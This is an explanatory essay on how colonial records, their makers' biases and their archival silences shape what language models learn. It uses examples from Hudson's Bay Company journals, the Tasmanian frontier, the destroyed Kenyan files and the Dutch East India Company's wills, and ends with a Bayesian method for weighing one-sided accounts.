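# How language models should weigh the accounts in colonial-era records

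## Colonial records and how they reach a language model

Colonial records are the documents that empires and the people attached to them produced while trading with, governing, teaching and fighting other societies. They include trading-post journals, consular dispatches, court files, mission letters and newspapers, and they make up a large part of the written evidence about many colonised societies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. Colonial records enter those collections directly, as scans and transcriptions, and indirectly, through later books and web pages based on them.

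The record-keeper (the person or office that wrote and kept a document) was usually a party to the events they recorded. Historians deal with this through source criticism, in which they ask who made a source, why, and what the maker could know. The answers differ a good deal from one record-keeper to another, for example between a fur trader and a bishop.

### Who kept the records

Trading companies wanted to know what their distant employees were doing with the stock. Almost from its founding in 1670, the Hudson's Bay Company, which ran a fur trade across much of what is now Canada, told its traders to keep a daily journal, send long letters home and do the accounts. The Government of Manitoba's *Types of Post Records* describes records of weather, arrivals and departures, and fur returns, as well as books of what "Indians" owed. Annual district reports gave the number and health of the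 local Indigenous people alongside each post's productivity. A trader could easily see who came to the post, what they brought and what they owed, and had much less reason to write about anything else.

A trader could deliberately leave a lot out of his records, as Peter Fidler did when he went up the South Saskatchewan River for the company in 1800. In NiCHE's *What Peter Fidler Didn’t Report*, the historian George Colpitts compares Fidler's official journal with a fuller copy that Fidler kept for himself. On August 31 the official entry records a compass bearing and a drift of sand. The private copy adds "great numbers of Tent places", with old hearths and the stone circles that had held the tents down. Colpitts thinks Fidler left these out because the official journal was a business document, written in the habits of bookkeeping. The official journal did include some Indigenous knowledge,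 though. Fidler put in maps of the Blackfoot world that visiting chiefs had drawn, and a London cartographer worked them into his own maps of the plains.

Officials wrote to inform their superiors and to look vigilant. The colonial state "was a bureaucracy", as Bellagamba, Greene and Klein (2013) write of African sources, and its files run from daily trivia to large questions of policy. Many archives have files labelled "Slavery". An official could sign a report without having seen what it described. *The Pulse of the Archive* (Stoler, 2009) describes how administrators in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, built their overviews of whole regions from hurried reports. These mixed what civil servants thought they saw with what an unnamed subordinate had told them and what they claimed other people had said. What a "native informant" said might survive as a few words of Malay with no story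 around them.

The Church Missionary Society, an Anglican body founded in 1799, required its missionaries to write journals and Annual Letters about their activities, according to the National Archives in London. The letters cover schools, medicine and language study as well as preaching, so they often describe parts of life that a trader's ledger does not. They also reached supporters at home through mission magazines, which printed news from abroad. According to an essay on the web project One More Voice, which draws on earlier scholarship, the concerns of missionaries and these supporters often biased what the magazines printed.

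Settlers' newspapers could criticize the colonial government. *Hickey's Bengal Gazette*, a Calcutta paper of the 1780s, attacked corruption in the East India Company and demanded the liberty to publish, as Bose (2012) recounts in a review of Partha Chatterjee's *The Black Hole of Empire*. Its editor meant the liberty of freeborn British subjects. But newspapers are less independent of official files than they look. Stoler found that newspapers in the Indies took material from the official record, and officials then used the newspapers as evidence.

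Colonial records include colonised people's own accounts as well as descriptions of them by others, so anyone who treats the records as only European opinion will miss a fair amount. The Hudson's Bay Company's miscellaneous post files hold depositions and petitions. Colonial courts took testimony, usually through an interpreter and a clerk. Indigenous clergy and catechists who worked for the missions wrote letters. Some people published histories, as Carl Christian Reindorf did for the Gold Coast and Asante in 1895 and Apollo Kaggwa did for Buganda in 1901.

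### Where silences enter

An archival silence is an event or statement that is missing from the surviving or accessible record. In *Silencing the past* (Trouillot, 2015; first published in 1995), the Haitian scholar Michel-Rolph Trouillot gives the standard account of how silences arise. He names four moments at which they enter history.

1. **Making sources** ("fact creation"). Somebody writes one thing down and not another. Fidler's tent circles never got into the official journal.
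2. **Assembling archives** ("fact assembly"). Somebody keeps some papers and not others. Governments destroyed or hid some files outright, but ordinary office routine does a lot by itself. For 1886 to 1912, according to Cadbury Research Library's *Using the Church Mission Society Archive* (2026), almost no original Annual Letters survive in the archive, and readers have to use extracts that the society's editors printed. The society's registers of missionaries listed Indigenous clergymen separately, tended to give them less detail, and stopped adding them after about 1915.
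3. **Retrieving facts** ("the making of narratives"). A historian picks some facts out of the archive and builds a story. Trouillot's own example is a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom later writers forgot. The evidence was already in the documents, and Trouillot only had to reposition it.
4. **Writing history "in the final instance"** ("retrospective significance"). Some stories become what everybody knows, and others stay in specialist books. Trouillot argues that Western historians as a body silenced the Haitian Revolution itself.

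Besides keeping records, archivists write the descriptions and indexes that largely determine what a reader can find, as *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022) points out. If no index lists a person's name, the page about that person may go unread for a century.

Trouillot warns against taking the list too literally. The moments overlap in real time, and they are tools for thinking, not a description of how any particular history came about. Silences also occur where sources are plentiful. Columbus's first voyage has many sources, and Trouillot finds the silences there in the conflicts between people who claimed Columbus for different purposes. The scheme is useful in practice because, as Trouillot puts it, "not all silences are equal". A better index can help researchers recover a forgotten colonel whose papers survive, but not someone whose words nobody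 wrote down.

Trouillot's list ends with written history, so extending it to language models requires two more steps.

The extra steps begin with digitisation. Cadbury Research Library estimates that a commercial publisher has put about two-thirds of the Church Missionary Society's archive on microfilm or online. The printed extracts from the Annual Letters are all available in digital form, but only some of the surviving handwritten letters are. Print is also easier than handwriting to turn into machine-readable text, so the extracts, which an editor in London had already cut, are more likely to reach a language model than the handwritten letters. The labels attached to records are passed on too. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) observes that the titles, places and descriptions attached to historical collections often follow classification systems inherited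 from colonial administrations, and that AI systems can reproduce them.

Once records are digitised, a developer decides which text to collect for training and which to filter out, which involves questions of language, quality, duplication and legal access. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), a statement by humanities scholars, makes eight claims, including that training data is not all equivalent and that generative AI can never be representative. These claims are scholarly arguments, not measurements. Waddington's *The Presence of Absence* (2026) directly links training data to Trouillot's subject, arguing that the data is itself an archive, shaped by decisions about what to record, what to digitise and whom to trust.

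### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. A computer shows it the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the one that actually came next would have scored higher. After repeating this over a vast number of passages, the resulting model calculates what *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) calls "the most probable continuation of a sequence".

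That procedure does not require the model to track a document's provenance, meaning who made it, when, where, for whom and how it survived. The model can learn to link the claim to the consul from "the consul reported that the river was closed", but not from "the river was closed" alone, unless the developer has added a label or another passage supplies the link. The Yale Herald's *We’re Building AI On A Broken Foundation* (2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, makes the same complaint about archives in general, that a document's history of custody and correction does not always stay with it once it becomes data.

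Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers people. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare sample answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Post-training can change a model's tone, how cautious it is, and how often it names its sources. It is a poor way to teach a model a large body of history that pretraining didn't include.

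A small comparison of colonial vocabulary gives an idea of how much a model's training text matters. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares a period-only model, which is trained only on text published before a chosen date, with a modern model of the BERT family. It maps which of fifty terms from nineteenth-century talk about civilisation and empire each model placed close together. In the period-only model, "progress" sat near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In the modern model, it sat near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

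*TimeCapsule* presents this comparison alongside a warning that safety training can hide the prejudices scholars want to study. The comparison is weak evidence for that warning, though the warning may well be right. BERT models do not normally go through safety training, so the difference more likely comes from the training text, and perhaps from the design of the two models. A map of word associations also doesn't show how either model would answer a question.

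### One sentence, from a dispatch to a model

In an invented example set in 1886, a British consul on a West African river writes to London that the chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause. The British government sends a gunboat. Several people then pass on the consul's sentence.

| Where it appears | Wording | Whose claim it seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, 1886 | "The chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause." | The consul's, over a signature |
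| Government reprint, 1887 | "The Consul reports that the chiefs have closed the river without cause." | The consul's, by office only |
| Newspaper, 1887 | "Reports from the coast have the chiefs closing the river without cause." | Somebody's |
| School textbook, 1930s | "In 1886 the chiefs closed the river without cause, and Britain restored order." | Nobody's |
| Website, 2000s | "Local chiefs closed the river for no reason in 1886, so Britain sent a gunboat." | Nobody's |
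| Model's answer | "Britain intervened in 1886 because local chiefs had closed the river without cause." | Nobody's |

Nobody in this chain has to lie for an account (a version of events that can be traced to someone who gave it) to end up stated as bare fact. The newspaper editor was short of space, and the textbook author had one line for the whole affair. *Unattributed adoption* is stating one party's account as plain fact without saying whose it is. The copying also makes the claim look better supported than it is, because two hundred web pages that descend from one dispatch still amount to one witness. The 1887 reprint may also be in the training text, and a model might name the consul if a user asked who made the claim, but most users won't ask.

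The story of the Black Hole of Calcutta is a real example of an account being passed on in much the same way, at least as far as the textbook. In 1756 the Nawab of Bengal, Siraj-ud-daulah, took the East India Company's fort at Calcutta. John Zephaniah Holwell, who had commanded there, wrote that the Nawab's soldiers shut 146 prisoners in a tiny cell overnight and that 123 of them died. According to UCLA's page on the episode, his is the only contemporary narrative. Thomas Babington Macaulay retold the story in an 1840 essay on Robert Clive. According to UCLA's report of a lecture by Chatterjee, that essay became standard reading for schoolchildren for the next hundred years.

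The story also reached Bengali writing. Nabin Chandra Sen's Bengali play of 1875 showed Siraj as a cutthroat tyrant, which Bose attributes to the English and English-influenced sources Sen probably had. About twenty years later, Akshaykumar Maitreya answered the play with other evidence from the period. An author's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whose account a text repeats. The story's name also spread without its source. In a 2009 memoir, the American actor Patrick Swayze wrote of going to "the black hole of Calcutta", meaning the city, without mentioning Holwell.

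### False, one-sided and absent

"The chiefs closed the river without cause" can go wrong in three ways, and they need different treatment.

The claim may be false. Perhaps the river was open all along and the consul had passed on a trader's rumour. Holwell's numbers also look false. One critic objected in 1896 that 146 people could not fit in the room, and other scholars put the dead at between 50 and 60, many of whom died of battle wounds. No one disputes that some prisoners died. A false claim needs correcting, and attributing it to the consul is not enough.

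The claim may be **true but told from one side**. If the chiefs closed the river because the traders had stopped paying the customary duties, then "closed the river" is correct, but "without cause" is the consul's opinion of the chiefs' reasons. A fact-checker who looked only at the date and the closure would approve the sentence. It should also name the consul and give the chiefs' reasons.

The other side's account may also be missing. Suppose the chiefs wrote a petition explaining themselves and nobody kept it. Even if a model attributed every word to the consul, the reader would still hear from only one party. To answer honestly, the model should also say that the chiefs' version is missing.

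A model can leave an account out of its answer even when that account is in its training text. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice, then supplied it when she asked why they had omitted it. A newer model did no better on the same prompt in March 2026. This was one question about forestry and not a test on colonial records, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show that the models had the material and did not use it. A model that leaned towards the same party over many questions, and further than the evidence warrants, would show *perspectival skew*.

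The training text also includes writing from after 1900, so a current model has very likely been trained on Holwell's figures, Macaulay's essay, and a century of argument against both. Because it includes modern scholarship critical of empire as well as the dispatches, nobody can predict a model's answers from the bias of the archive alone. That scholarship can also lead a model to err in the other direction, by treating whatever a consul wrote as false because a consul wrote it, even though a self-serving dispatch may still have the date right.

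## Finding out what colonial archives leave out

A language model can tell a reader that one party's account is missing only if somebody noticed the gap and wrote about it. People do this less often than they should, because a gap is harder to spot than a mistake. Anyone can check a wrong date, but someone reading a file may see no sign that it once held a petition.

Sorting archival silences by cause helps people who build or test models, because the cause largely determines what can be done about them. Sometimes nobody wrote an account down, or an official recorded it in his own words instead of the speaker's. Sometimes people burned or hid the records. Many other records survive, but nobody has indexed, transcribed or scanned them.

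### What nobody wrote down

Błoch, Martos Oms and Santana (2025), in *Introduction to Knowledge Production in the Black and African Digital Humanities*, worked with Portuguese records on Africa from 1640 to 1822. They know of no evidence for written language in Angola before the Portuguese arrived, though people there used pictograms to support a spoken tradition. Local rulers called sobas governed much of the region, but the names of many are lost, and others are known by little more than a name. Becampolo Có, who ruled in Bissau in the late seventeenth century, hardly appears online, while Queen Nzinga of Ndongo and Matamba has Wikipedia entries in 38 languages. A model will therefore have plenty of material on Nzinga and almost none on most of her contemporaries. Oral tradition and archaeology might change that, but better scanning won't.

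Other events went unrecorded because the people responsible wanted to hide them. Men who killed a camp of sleeping families had good reasons not to report it, and the magistrate who should have reported it may have been one of the killers. Historians of Australia have long argued about how to treat official files that are sparse for this reason.

### The dispute over killings on the Australian frontier

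Fewer than 250 Aboriginal Tasmanians survived the Black War with the settlers, which lasted from 1823 to 1834. Estimates of how many the settlers killed have tended to depend on which sources a historian trusted, as Lyndall Ryan shows in a chapter of *Passionate Histories* (2010). In 1870 James Bonwick, a schoolteacher who had interviewed old colonists, described 16 massacres with at least 300 dead. Five years later James Calder, a former surveyor general, went through nineteen volumes of official papers in Hobart and found no trustworthy record of more than four people dying in any one encounter.

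Historians continued to trust the official papers. In his 1992 survey of the written record, Brian Plomley treated magistrates' statements as mostly factual and blamed the errors on the magistrates' informants. Henry Reynolds relied on that survey in 1995 when he estimated that Europeans killed between 150 and 250 Tasmanians after 1824. Ryan herself had largely avoided Bonwick's interviews in her 1981 book. She recorded six massacres and thought most victims had died one or two at a time.

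Keith Windschuttle's *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002) accused Ryan and others of asserting deaths that no document supported. Windschuttle also used Plomley's survey. According to Ryan, he found that massacres in Tasmania were rare and concluded that the war killed twice as many settlers as Aboriginal people. His best-known evidence was three footnotes that Ryan had used to support her account of killings by roving parties, the armed bands that hunted Aboriginal people. Windschuttle said that none of the three sources mentioned a killing.

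Ryan replied in a letter to *The Australian* in January 2003. Quiggin (2003) writes in *Ryan hits back* that he had thought it reasonable to assume Windschuttle had caught her out, and decided after reading the letter that Windschuttle was the one in trouble. However, an Evatt Foundation article highly critical of Windschuttle still grants that the sources did not support some of Ryan's claims. It also reports that a hostile search through Reynolds's work turned up one misread quotation, which Reynolds promptly acknowledged.

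Bad footnotes are a fault, but they don't settle whether Windschuttle's test was fair. Martin, in a review of *Whitewash*, a 2003 collection of replies to Windschuttle, thinks he read too much into the quantity of official paperwork from early Tasmania. Ryan accuses him of "report discounting". She says that for each of eleven alleged massacres, he threw out all the evidence except the one item that contradicted the allegation. She also cites the French sociologist Jacques Semelin, who argues that killers usually act in secret and get rid of the physical evidence, and that witnesses stay quiet until the danger of revenge or prosecution has passed. A historian therefore has to piece a case together from scattered sources, many of them late.

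Ryan is a party to this dispute and her summaries of Windschuttle are not neutral, but she seems right on the central point. If officials would have kept quiet about a massacre, the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no massacre took place. It also doesn't show that one did, so a historian still needs some positive evidence.

Ryan's team later handled the problem much more carefully than either side had in 2002, in a national map that the University of Newcastle published in stages between 2017 and 2024. The team defines a frontier massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. It chose six because hunting and foraging groups often numbered about twenty, so six deaths would remove nearly a third and leave the survivors open to further attack.

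The rules for numbers are cautious. If the records give between six and ten dead, the team enters six. If the sources show a massacre but give no number, historians who know the region estimate one, and this is where a sceptic has most to object to. Each entry lists its sources and carries a rating:

- **One star:** reliable evidence that a massacre occurred, but more corroboration would help.
- **Two stars:** better evidence, such as two sources or a detailed police report.
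- **Three stars:** several reliable sources that agree and give a fair amount of detail.

The final version of the map has 438 sites and at least 10,657 dead. Colonists killed the overwhelming majority of the victims, though 13 of the massacres had non-Aboriginal victims. The previous version had fewer sites, 421, but more dead, 11,257. The total fell mainly because the team cut some very large estimates that rested on late and poorly corroborated sources. That is reassuring about the team's honesty, but it also shows the weakness of Semelin's advice, since people who talk freely after fifty years may also exaggerate. The team warns that a massacre could have happened without appearing on the map.

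Arguments continue over how many Aboriginal people died when soldiers fired on them at Risdon Cove, Tasmania, in 1804. The official record gives three dead, while Ryan put the number between 30 and 50. Seymour, Brown and Karge defend the official figure in *The $5000 History Prize is Still Unclaimed*, as they did in a 2022 book. People have long guessed at what the record leaves out. Ryan (2009) reports in *The long shadow of remembrance* that a writer suggested in 1898 that the soldiers' cannon might have held a blank, since nobody had any way to decide. A model that gave either death toll as fact would be adopting one side's account.

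### What officials wrote in place of other people's words

Some people appear in the records at length but still don't speak for themselves. *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* mentions about 900 testimonies from Berbice, a Dutch colony in what is now Guyana, where officials interrogated people after enslaved people rebelled in 1763. The testimonies are valuable, but the officials chose the questions, and the people answering could expect punishment for a wrong answer. Documents from the Dembos region of Angola stay closer to the speaker's own words. A soba, or local chief, made a declaration aloud, and a local scribe translated it into Portuguese, often leaving some words in Kimbundu, the local language.

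A single word in a colonial record can obscure what happened. *The Queenslander*, a colonial newspaper, explained in 1880 that "dispersal" was bush slang for a wholesale massacre. A model that reads the word literally will conclude that police broke up a crowd. *When Archives Break Hearts* (Luthra, 2025) gives a milder example from Dutch files, in which a clerk wrote of "escaped slaves" where a reader today might see people seeking freedom.

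British officials wrote most of what survives about peasant revolts in colonial India, and they wrote it while trying to put the revolts down. In *Elementary Aspects of Peasant Insurgency in Colonial India* (1983), the Indian historian Ranajit Guha treats the officials' hostile language as evidence, setting aside their judgements and keeping the observations behind them. An official who complained of a "dacoit village", a village of bandits, was unintentionally reporting that the whole village had joined the revolt. "Contagion" meant that neighbouring villages sympathised and were joining too. "Lawlessness" could mean that peasants were defying laws they thought unjust.

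In an essay of the same year, "The Prose of Counter-Insurgency", Guha followed the official view through three layers of writing. Officials sent reports during a revolt, they or their colleagues later wrote memoirs and histories, and modern historians then used both. Guha found traces of the official view even in the work of historians who admired the rebels. The leaders of the Santal rising of 1855 said that a god had commanded them to fight. Some radical historians treated this as a trick to rouse the followers, and so left the rebels' explanation out of histories that favoured the rebels. A model's training text includes those histories too, so adding more sympathetic histories to it will not necessarily recover what the rebels said.

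Readers can apply Guha's method too mechanically. Some people whom colonial records call dacoits really were bandits, and a reader who treats every such insult as evidence of rebellion will mistake many criminals for rebels. Only checking a second source can reliably prevent this error.

Ann Laura Stoler thinks historians were too quick to read colonial records against the grain, before they understood the officials' own categories. In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), she studies what officials decided to count, when a label appeared and why they kept arguing about it. In the Dutch East Indies, for example, officials used *Inlandsche kinderen*, literally "native children", for people of mixed descent and poor whites born in the colony, but never fully settled whom the label covered. The thick files on these people show that the government worried about who counted as European, but they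 are a much poorer guide to how the people lived.

Guha would read a file headed "Disturbances" to find out what the disturbers were trying to do. Stoler would ask why the office had such a heading and which events it never filed there. Both methods need the official's exact words as evidence, so a developer who cleans a dataset by replacing "dispersal" with a plainer word, or by dropping pages with ugly language, removes that evidence.

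### What people destroyed or hid

War caused some of the worst losses. During the Dutch occupation of Luanda in the 1640s, soldiers of the Dutch West India Company caught a convoy carrying the city council's papers and threw them into the Bengo River. Many of the surviving records therefore start in 1649. The kings of Kongo kept their own archive, which European visitors described in the nineteenth century. When the historian Louis Jadin asked about it in 1952, he learned that it had been lost in a war in 1918.

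British officials destroyed records as a matter of policy. As British rule in India ended in 1947, they burned so many papers that newspapers reported a pall of smoke over Delhi. Later officials concluded that they should control the burning more carefully. In early 1961 the Colonial Office sent standard instructions to its East African territories, following a pattern that officials had worked out in the Gold Coast before it became independent Ghana. Governors were not to leave behind papers that might embarrass the British government, the police, soldiers or informers, that might expose intelligence sources, or that the new ministers might use "unethically".

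In Kenya, officials divided the files into "legacy" files, which would go to the new government, and "watch" files, which would be sent to London or burned. Only a British subject "of European descent" in the Kenya government's service could take part. Under the instructions, legacy files could not refer to watch files, and nobody could reveal that the watch series existed. When officials removed a file, they put a dummy in its place if they could, to keep the numbering continuous. A historian who later checked for missing numbers would not have noticed the removal.

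A woman who had worked as a clerk at Government House in Nairobi recalled spending weeks burning bundles of documents in a brazier on the governor's lawn. On December 3, 1963, nine days before Kenya's independence, a plane carried three crates holding about 1,500 files to Gatwick. Colonies handled their records very differently, and some governors tried to save as many as they could.

Kenya asked Britain for its colonial files in 1967, 1974 and the early 1980s, and Britain refused each time. British and Kenyan guards had abused veterans of the Mau Mau rising of 1952 to 1960 in detention. In 2006 lawyers preparing the veterans' case asked the Foreign Office for its remaining documents, and it denied having any. In 2011, with the case in court, it admitted having them. The first count was about 8,800 files from 37 territories, and the final count was about 20,000 from 41. Anthony Cary, a former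 diplomat who investigated for the Foreign Office, blamed bad management and a loss of institutional memory, although he also found that many staff knew about the files. The historians Mandy Banton and Shohei Sato don't believe mismanagement fully explains what happened.

The Kenyan files changed the history of the emergency mostly by showing who had known about the abuse. They included minutes of war councils that worked out policies for interrogation and for "screening", the questioning of suspects, and the attorney general's advice to the governor that "if we are going to sin, we must sin quietly". After that it was hard to blame the abuse on a few brutal guards. In 2012 the British government did not dispute that the claimants had suffered torture, but argued that too much time had passed for a fair trial. The judge disagreed, partly because the colonial government had kept such careful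 records. In 2013 Britain apologised and agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 claimants. The veterans' account had been right on the main point for decades, while officials kept the evidence out of the accessible records.

The release has not filled the gap, and nobody knows how much was burned. Caroline Elkins, a historian who gave expert evidence for the veterans, noted that the first batch in 2012 left out the emergency years in Cyprus and had little on those in Malaya. Much of the collection concerns dull subjects such as finance and tourism. The National Archives has said it can't afford to digitise the whole series, so what a model's training data contains from these files is probably mainly what journalists, lawyers and historians have quoted.

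### What survives but few people can find

The Dutch East India Company's archive in The Hague contains about 10,000 wills. They mention wives, servants, enslaved people and neighbours from across Asia, but the old index lists only the European men who made the wills. Noot and Shutt (2021), in *Unsilencing the VOC testaments*, ran a pilot to build new indexes for women and for Indigenous people. Indexing the wills is awkward because they fill 51 inventory numbers in no logical order.

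The larger project behind *Unsilencing Colonial Archives* tried to automate the work with named entity recognition, in which software marks every mention of a person, place or organisation in a text. People first made 68,429 annotations by hand across 2,193 pages. They included people the wills mention but don't name, which matters when a will leaves money to "his slave". The researchers then trained software on these examples.

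The software reached an F1 score of about 0.63. F1, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), combines precision (P), the share of the software's marks that are right, and recall (R), the share of real mentions that it finds. If precision and recall were equal, the software would have missed more than a third of the mentions, and more than a third of its marks would have been wrong. A historian would have to check every result, but the output would still be better than an index that leaves these people out.

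Portuguese records show how uneven digitisation can be within one empire. By 2006 archivists had produced 31 digital inventories for Brazil's colonial papers in Lisbon. Błoch and colleagues report that by 2024 staff had digitised all the Cabo Verde papers in the same archive and part of the Angola and Guinea material. Nobody had scanned or microfilmed the Mozambique papers, which include writings by Africans and Asians. The catalogue entry for the Dembos papers lists their language only as Portuguese, although they also contain Kimbundu.

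The software used to read these records can introduce omissions of its own. Błoch and colleagues tested a general-purpose name-finder for Portuguese on a short passage listing letters to a soba and other Angolan rulers. It missed the word "soba" and put three of the four names or titles it did find in the wrong category. To check whether old-fashioned spelling was the cause, they tried a model they had trained on the Lisbon archive itself, where it was 96.5 percent accurate. It made errors on the same African words, but got everything right when they replaced those words with European Portuguese equivalents.

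This was only one passage, but the swap makes it fairly clear that the vocabulary caused the error. The error also carried over into the network the researchers drew of titles that occur together in the documents, so they had to add the sobas by hand. Otherwise, the diagram would have shown captains and governors running Angola, with hardly any African rulers.

Large language models had trouble with the same vocabulary. Błoch and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain eight terms from another set of Angolan papers. They first told the models that the word came from Kimbundu, then added the passage it appeared in, and finally the place and century. For most terms, no model gave the right meaning even with all this information. The main exceptions were "banza" and "sanzala", which had spread elsewhere. Most of the models explained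 "sanzala", which originally referred to a community, through its Brazilian descendant *senzala*, the slave quarters on a plantation.

The answers were often confident anyway. Only Claude said that it could not find sources for its explanations, and it was still usually wrong. These models are now old and the test covered only eight words, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would do. The likely cause remains, though. In the historical section of one large Portuguese corpus, the researchers found 184 uses of "soba", most from Brazilian novels and none from an African archive.

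A scanned page may still be unreadable. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) built questions from newspapers published in Curaçao, Quebec and Havana for *A Dual-View Analysis of Multiple Languages in Colonial Newspapers*. Many of the questions were about notices in which enslavers described people who had fled. The researchers tested some models on clean text and others on images of the pages.

| Newspaper language | Best F1 on clean text (GPT-4o) | Best F1 on page images (GPT-5.2) |
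|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| English and French | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The columns come from different models and different sets of questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much worse models do with page images than with text. Still, the later model did much worse with the images than the earlier one did with the text. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Until a developer has checked, it is safer to assume that the model cannot read parts of a scanned colonial newspaper.

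### Where better search stops helping

Archivists disagree about how much any of this can achieve. Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, interviewed 20 professionals, mostly from large institutions in Europe and the United States. They consider AI useful for describing and searching records, and argue that the people who build AI tools need to work much more closely with archivists. Few of their interviewees came from the Global South, so the study includes few views from people whose ancestors appear in the records.

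Luthra, who spent a year as a guest researcher with GLOBALISE, a Dutch project that is making East India Company records searchable, is more doubtful. "Better search engines don't change whose voices are in the archive", she writes, and a warning label doesn't restore a missing account. She is right about accounts that nobody wrote down, but her point is too strong for the Dutch wills, because the people missing from the index do appear in the documents.

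Her other objection is about permission. Some communities discover that a foreign archive holds their sacred objects only when the archive puts them online. The people Luthra interviewed wanted communities to decide whether an archive digitises such objects and who may see them. A developer trying to fill gaps in the archive could easily include information that somebody meant to withhold. The Newcastle team handles a similar problem by giving each massacre site's location only to within about 250 metres, partly to protect the sites from desecration.

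### A checklist for recording a silence

The Newcastle map is a good example of how to record what an archive leaves out, because it keeps the estimate, the range, the sources and the researchers' confidence in separate fields. The same approach works for missing documents and people. A note like the ones below can accompany a document into a training set or a retrieval collection, where a language model might use it. If there is no evidence that the missing document or person ever existed, the note should say that their existence is only suspected.

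| Question | Example: the Kongo royal archive | Example: people missing from the index to the Dutch wills |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | The papers that the kings of Kongo kept, including records of their dealings with Portugal | Index entries for women, enslaved people and other non-Europeans |
| How did it go missing? | It perished in a war in 1918 | The index covers only the European men who made the wills |
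| How do we know? | One visitor copied selected papers in 1858, and another described the archive in 1880 | The people appear in the wills themselves |
| What other evidence exists? | The 1858 copies, missionaries' letters, and letters between the king and the Dembos rulers | The full text of about 10,000 wills |
| Whose account is that evidence? | Partly European visitors and missionaries, partly African rulers | The person making the will, in a form that company clerks would accept |
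| How sure are we? | Sure that the archive existed, unsure what most of it contained | Sure that the people are there, unsure how many there are |
| Can anyone recover it? | Not the originals, but further copies may turn up | Yes, with software and a good deal of human checking |
| Who should have a say before publication? | Kongo communities and the archives that hold the copies | Descendants, where anyone can trace them |

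## Deciding how much weight an account deserves

After identifying what is missing from the records, a reader still has to decide how far to believe the accounts that survived. Historians have a set of questions for this, and people who build or test language models can use the same ones.

If parties with opposed interests agree that something happened, a model can state it as fact. If only one party supports a claim, the model should name that party. If the parties contradict each other, it should give each version with the evidence for it, and say which is better supported when one is. It should also mention that an account is missing when that account could change the reader's mind. Answers can still be short, and a model can reply with just "1897" when someone asks what year British troops took Benin City.

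The difficult part is working out which version is better supported.

### Putting numbers on a report

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, are the same as a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 are the same as 80%. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

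Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a consul is four times as likely to report that a river is closed when it is closed as when it is open, the ratio is 4. A report with a ratio of 1 is useless as evidence, and a report with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim.

Nobody can measure how often a consul in 1886 would have lied about a river, so the numbers in examples like this are guesses. They are useful because they show how much each consideration matters and help two people who disagree find the guess they disagree about. If changing a guess from 0.6 to 0.7 flips the conclusion, the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and a model shouldn't sound sure. A model doesn't need to include these percentages in its answer.

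### How close the writer was

Suppose a witness to a fight would say that the villagers fired first 80% of the time if they did, and 10% of the time if they didn't. That report is 8 times as likely if the villagers fired first as if they didn't. Now suppose the witness tells a trader, who tells the consul, and each retelling has a 20% chance of reversing who fired first. The ratio falls to about 2.6 after one retelling and about 1.7 after two, so the consul's written account is very weak evidence, however official it looks. The reports that Stoler studied in the Dutch East Indies passed through similar chains of retelling, and some of the people in the chain were not named.

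The same document can be close to one event and far from another. A consul might have watched the gunboat arrive, heard about the closure from a trader, and guessed at the chiefs' reasons, so each of these parts of his dispatch needs its own ratio. A late account can still come from someone close to the event. A woman who described in 1930 what she saw as a girl in 1886 was closer to the event than a London editor who wrote about it in 1887, although her memory had had longer to change.

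### What the writer stood to gain

Suppose the consul wants a gunboat. If the chiefs closed the river without cause, there is a 0.9 chance that he will say so. If they had a good reason, there is still a 0.6 chance that he will say they had none. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so his claim moves a reader from 50% to only 60%.

He might instead write that British traders provoked the closure by refusing to pay the customary duties. He would rather keep this quiet, so even if it is true, the chance that he writes it is only 0.3. But he would hardly ever make it up, so the chance that he writes it if it is false is 0.01. The ratio is 0.3/0.01, or 30, which moves the reader from even odds to 97%. Historians call this an admission against interest. Such admissions are less common than complaints but much stronger evidence.

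The consul's complaint looks much stronger to a reader who was already hostile to the chiefs. A reader who starts at odds of 9 to 1 (90%) that the chiefs were being unreasonable ends at 13.5 to 1 (93%) after reading the same weak dispatch, so almost all of that confidence comes from what the reader already believed.

It is a mistake in most cases to treat a self-serving claim as evidence of the opposite, as some people wary of colonial sources do. The likelihood ratio for the consul's complaint is still above 1, so the complaint makes his claim slightly more likely to be true. It would count against the claim only if he were more likely to write it when the claim was false. This sometimes happens, for example when a prison governor reports that the inmates are in excellent health only after somebody has complained about deaths.

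The chiefs had interests too. If they wrote a petition to get their duties restored, they had a reason to say that the traders had stopped paying. A model that discounts the consul's account because of his interests, but doesn't do the same with the chiefs' account, favours the chiefs instead of the consul.

### Who copied whom

If the consul's report multiplies the odds by 4, a reader starting from even odds should end at 80%. Finding four reprints by editors who print whatever arrives from the consulate shouldn't change that. Those editors would have printed the report whether or not it was true, so each reprint multiplies the odds by 1. A reader who counted the original and each reprint as separate witnesses would multiply the odds by 4 five times, or 1,024 in total, and wrongly end at 99.9%.

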